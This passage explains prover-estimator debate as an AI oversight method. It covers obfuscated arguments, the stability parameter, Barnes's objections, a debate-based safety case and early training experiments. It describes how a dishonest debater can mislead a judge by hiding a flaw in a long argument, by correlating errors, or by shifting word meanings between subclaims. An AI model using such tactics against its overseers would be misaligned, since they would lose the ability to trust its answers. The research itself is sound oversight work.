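The natural way to debate a long proof is to split it in half again and again, as Alice and Bob did with the primes below a million. Each claim says that a stretch of the proof is correct, and it holds only if both halves are, so ρ is 2. A proof of N steps takes log₂ N rounds. The training signal, the extra reward that Alice gets for honesty, shrinks by ρ in each round, so it is about

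1/2^(log₂ N) = 1/N

(The opening payment adds one more factor of 2.) With 1,024 steps, the debate takes ten rounds and the signal is about one in a thousand. With a million steps, the signal is about one in a million.

Bob could do as well without using any probabilities. If one of the N steps is false and he picks a half at random in each round, he also reaches the false step with probability 1/N, so training would need about N debates for him to catch the flaw once.

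Splitting the proof into more pieces doesn't help. With 32 pieces in each of two rounds, ρ is 32, and 32² is again 1,024. A conjunctive argument of N steps carries a factor of N however it is divided, so the contractor gains no advantage by rearranging his list.

An argument with redundancy does much better. Suppose the main claim depends on a majority of 60 subclaims, each subclaim depends on a majority of 60 smaller ones, and two thirds of the claims at each level are true. The bottom level has 3,600 claims, but ρ is 4 in each round, so the signal is about 1/16. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare such figures with a blind search for a single flaw, which would succeed here once in 3,600 tries.

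That comparison overstates the protocol's advantage, because a single flaw can't overturn a majority of this kind. If Alice lists 40 of the 60 subclaims as true and the main claim is false, at least ten of the 40 must be false. Bob would pick a false one at least a quarter of the time by choosing at random from her list. If he did the same at the next level, he would reach a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/16, which is the same order of magnitude as the protocol's signal. So stability seems to account for much of the protocol's performance, and it also makes random spot checks effective.

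### The error in the first version

The first version of the paper required ρ to be less than 1, so errors were supposed to shrink as they moved up to the main claim. In an example from Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Bob gives each subclaim a probability of 90 percent and should therefore give the main claim about 95 percent.

With the worst arrangement of errors, ρ is at least 1 for every decomposition whose answer can change at all. If a set of subclaims would overturn the main claim by being wrong, and they are all wrong together with probability ε, then the main claim is off by ε, as much as each subclaim.

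The first definition missed this because it limited Bob's conditional probabilities instead of his marginal ones. Given any answers to the earlier subclaims, his probability for the next one had to be within ε of the truth. For the claim that needs two of its three subclaims to be true, with ε at 0.1, Bob had to give the second subclaim at least 0.9 even if the first had turned out false. The most doubt he could create about the main claim was 0.028, the probability that at least two of the three subclaims fail when each fails independently with probability 0.1.

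But the debate doesn't force Bob to answer like that. He can say that all three subclaims are true with probability 0.9 and all three are false with probability 0.1. Each subclaim then gets 0.9, and so does the main claim. His probability for the second subclaim given that the first is false is 0, which is as wrong as it could be, so the old guarantee didn't apply to him. Yet that number matters only when the first subclaim is false, which he gives a probability of 0.1.

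The revised definition constrains only the marginal probabilities and lets Bob correlate the errors in any way, so ρ is now at least 1 for any decomposition that matters. The original definition treated related steps as independent, the same mistake made by the jurors and school boards discussed earlier.

The correction also weakens a remedy that the first version offered for unstable arguments. Alice could support each step with many independent pieces of evidence and let the majority decide, a method that John von Neumann used in the 1950s to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. If the pieces are independent and mostly right, the majority is almost always right. But if Bob may choose how the errors are correlated, he can say that all the evidence for a step fails together. A chain of q steps then has a ρ of at least q, however much evidence supports each step.

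A judge could restrict Bob to independent errors if she knew that the evidence was independent. It may not be. Three studies of the same soil from the same laboratory, for example, may be no better than one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that asking the human judge more questions is not enough to establish independence, and that safety depends on independence if a debate relies on such votes.

### Barnes's reservations

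Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title somewhat misleading.

Barnes objects that a judge can easily reject obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard problem, which she and Christiano posed, was how to tell such arguments from honest ones that look the same, and she doesn't think the new protocol solves their original examples. She also points out that stability, as the first version defined it, excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step.

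The corrected definition no longer excludes such a proof, so the theorem covers it. But the proof's ρ equals its number of steps, which makes the guaranteed reward too small to train on. Her objection therefore still holds. The honest arguments in her physics experiments were long and needed nearly all their steps, so they would receive very little credit under this protocol.

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the 2025 safety-case sketch, asked why she didn't regard the result as more important. Many people had worried that a dishonest debater would win with an obfuscated argument, and the theorem shows how to prevent that. Both have a point, because removing the reward for obfuscation matters a great deal when training an AI system but helps much less in judging whether a particular long argument is sound.

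Barnes sees two ways the problem might still be manageable. One is that obfuscated arguments seldom arise in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because people who know something can usually find a short and stable argument for it. She allows that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thinks counterexamples are easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any translated examples. It may translate a sentence correctly without being able to give a short argument that the translation is right.

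She also hopes for a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. In the example of the 617-digit number, the debaters understand the proof behind the quick test well enough to spot a false lemma, but they don't know which interval contains a factor. A judge who could see that difference could trust the argument based on the quick test, even though it is long and needs every step.

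Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and added that, besides being stable, the argument must be compact and Alice must know the answers to her subclaims. Without the last requirement, she could satisfy stability by using mathematical tricks to restate a question in a highly redundant form that nobody can evaluate.

### The blank box in the safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written at the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, shows where stability would fit in a full safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. In this safety case, an AI company wants to use an AI agent for its own research, on tasks that would take a person one to three weeks.

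The company can't check the agent's answers directly, so the sketch compares them with the result of an imaginary debate that explores every argument and counterargument. Real debates only approximate this result, because each follows a single path and training never reaches a perfect equilibrium. The safety case therefore needs a claim that small changes in the probabilities don't change the outcome. Every claim in the diagram should end in a box of evidence, but the box under this one is blank because the team didn't yet know how to support the claim.

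The sketch suggests that researchers could get around the gap by aiming only for honest answers instead of correct ones, or by converting an unstable computation into a stable one and showing that the results are nearly the same. Without either, unstable questions get no answer. That is acceptable for safety, but nobody knows how many research questions would go unanswered.

It also identifies a weakness that stability doesn't address. A debater can still shift the meaning of a word from one subclaim to the next, as in the debate about "the iceberg", because the judge sees only one of the subclaims. Older debate rules with cross-examination expose this shift, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

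The safety case is itself a conjunctive argument, because it needs four main claims to be true: that training has reached an equilibrium, that the agent rarely errs there, that its error rate stays low during use, and that so few errors can't cause a disaster. If each claim independently had a 0.9 probability of being true, the probability that all four are true would be about 0.66. The sketch treats its claims as true or false, but recommends that a real safety case give probabilities and that developers combine it with independent arguments for safety. The version published as a paper concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques."

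### Testing the protocol

Guan and Hou made what they call the first full attempt to train models with the protocol. The estimator gave poor probabilities, and the prover hardly changed during training, with an average reward that stayed negative or close to zero. The prover's subclaims often drifted from the claims they were meant to establish, so the debates had no decomposition to test for stability. Training their largest model for 120 rounds took four days.

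The experiment didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, and the estimator didn't learn from the debaters' rewards, so it provides little evidence about whether the protocol defeats obfuscation. However, it shows that the theorem's assumptions can fail even when no one is trying to deceive the judge.

Pfau proposed a test that would be harder to pass with a tidy proof. The debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of one theorem uses another theorem, and only the debaters, not the judge, see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about what is natural or usual in mathematics. Pfau is unsure what independent evidence would look like in that case. Instead of experiments that look for a statistically significant improvement, Barnes would prefer ones with well-trained human judges and a demanding standard,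 such as reaching the correct answer almost every time.

In the revised paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose having a machine check mathematical subclaims. Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, could do this without a human judge's errors. It could also make long proofs easier to debate, because the debate could stop at claims too large for a person to check. Suppose a proof has a million steps and Lean can check a thousand at a time. Repeatedly halving the proof would then take about ten rounds instead of twenty, and the training signal would rise from about one in a million to one in a thousand. Lean would not help with the contractor's soil report, because it can check only formally stated claims.
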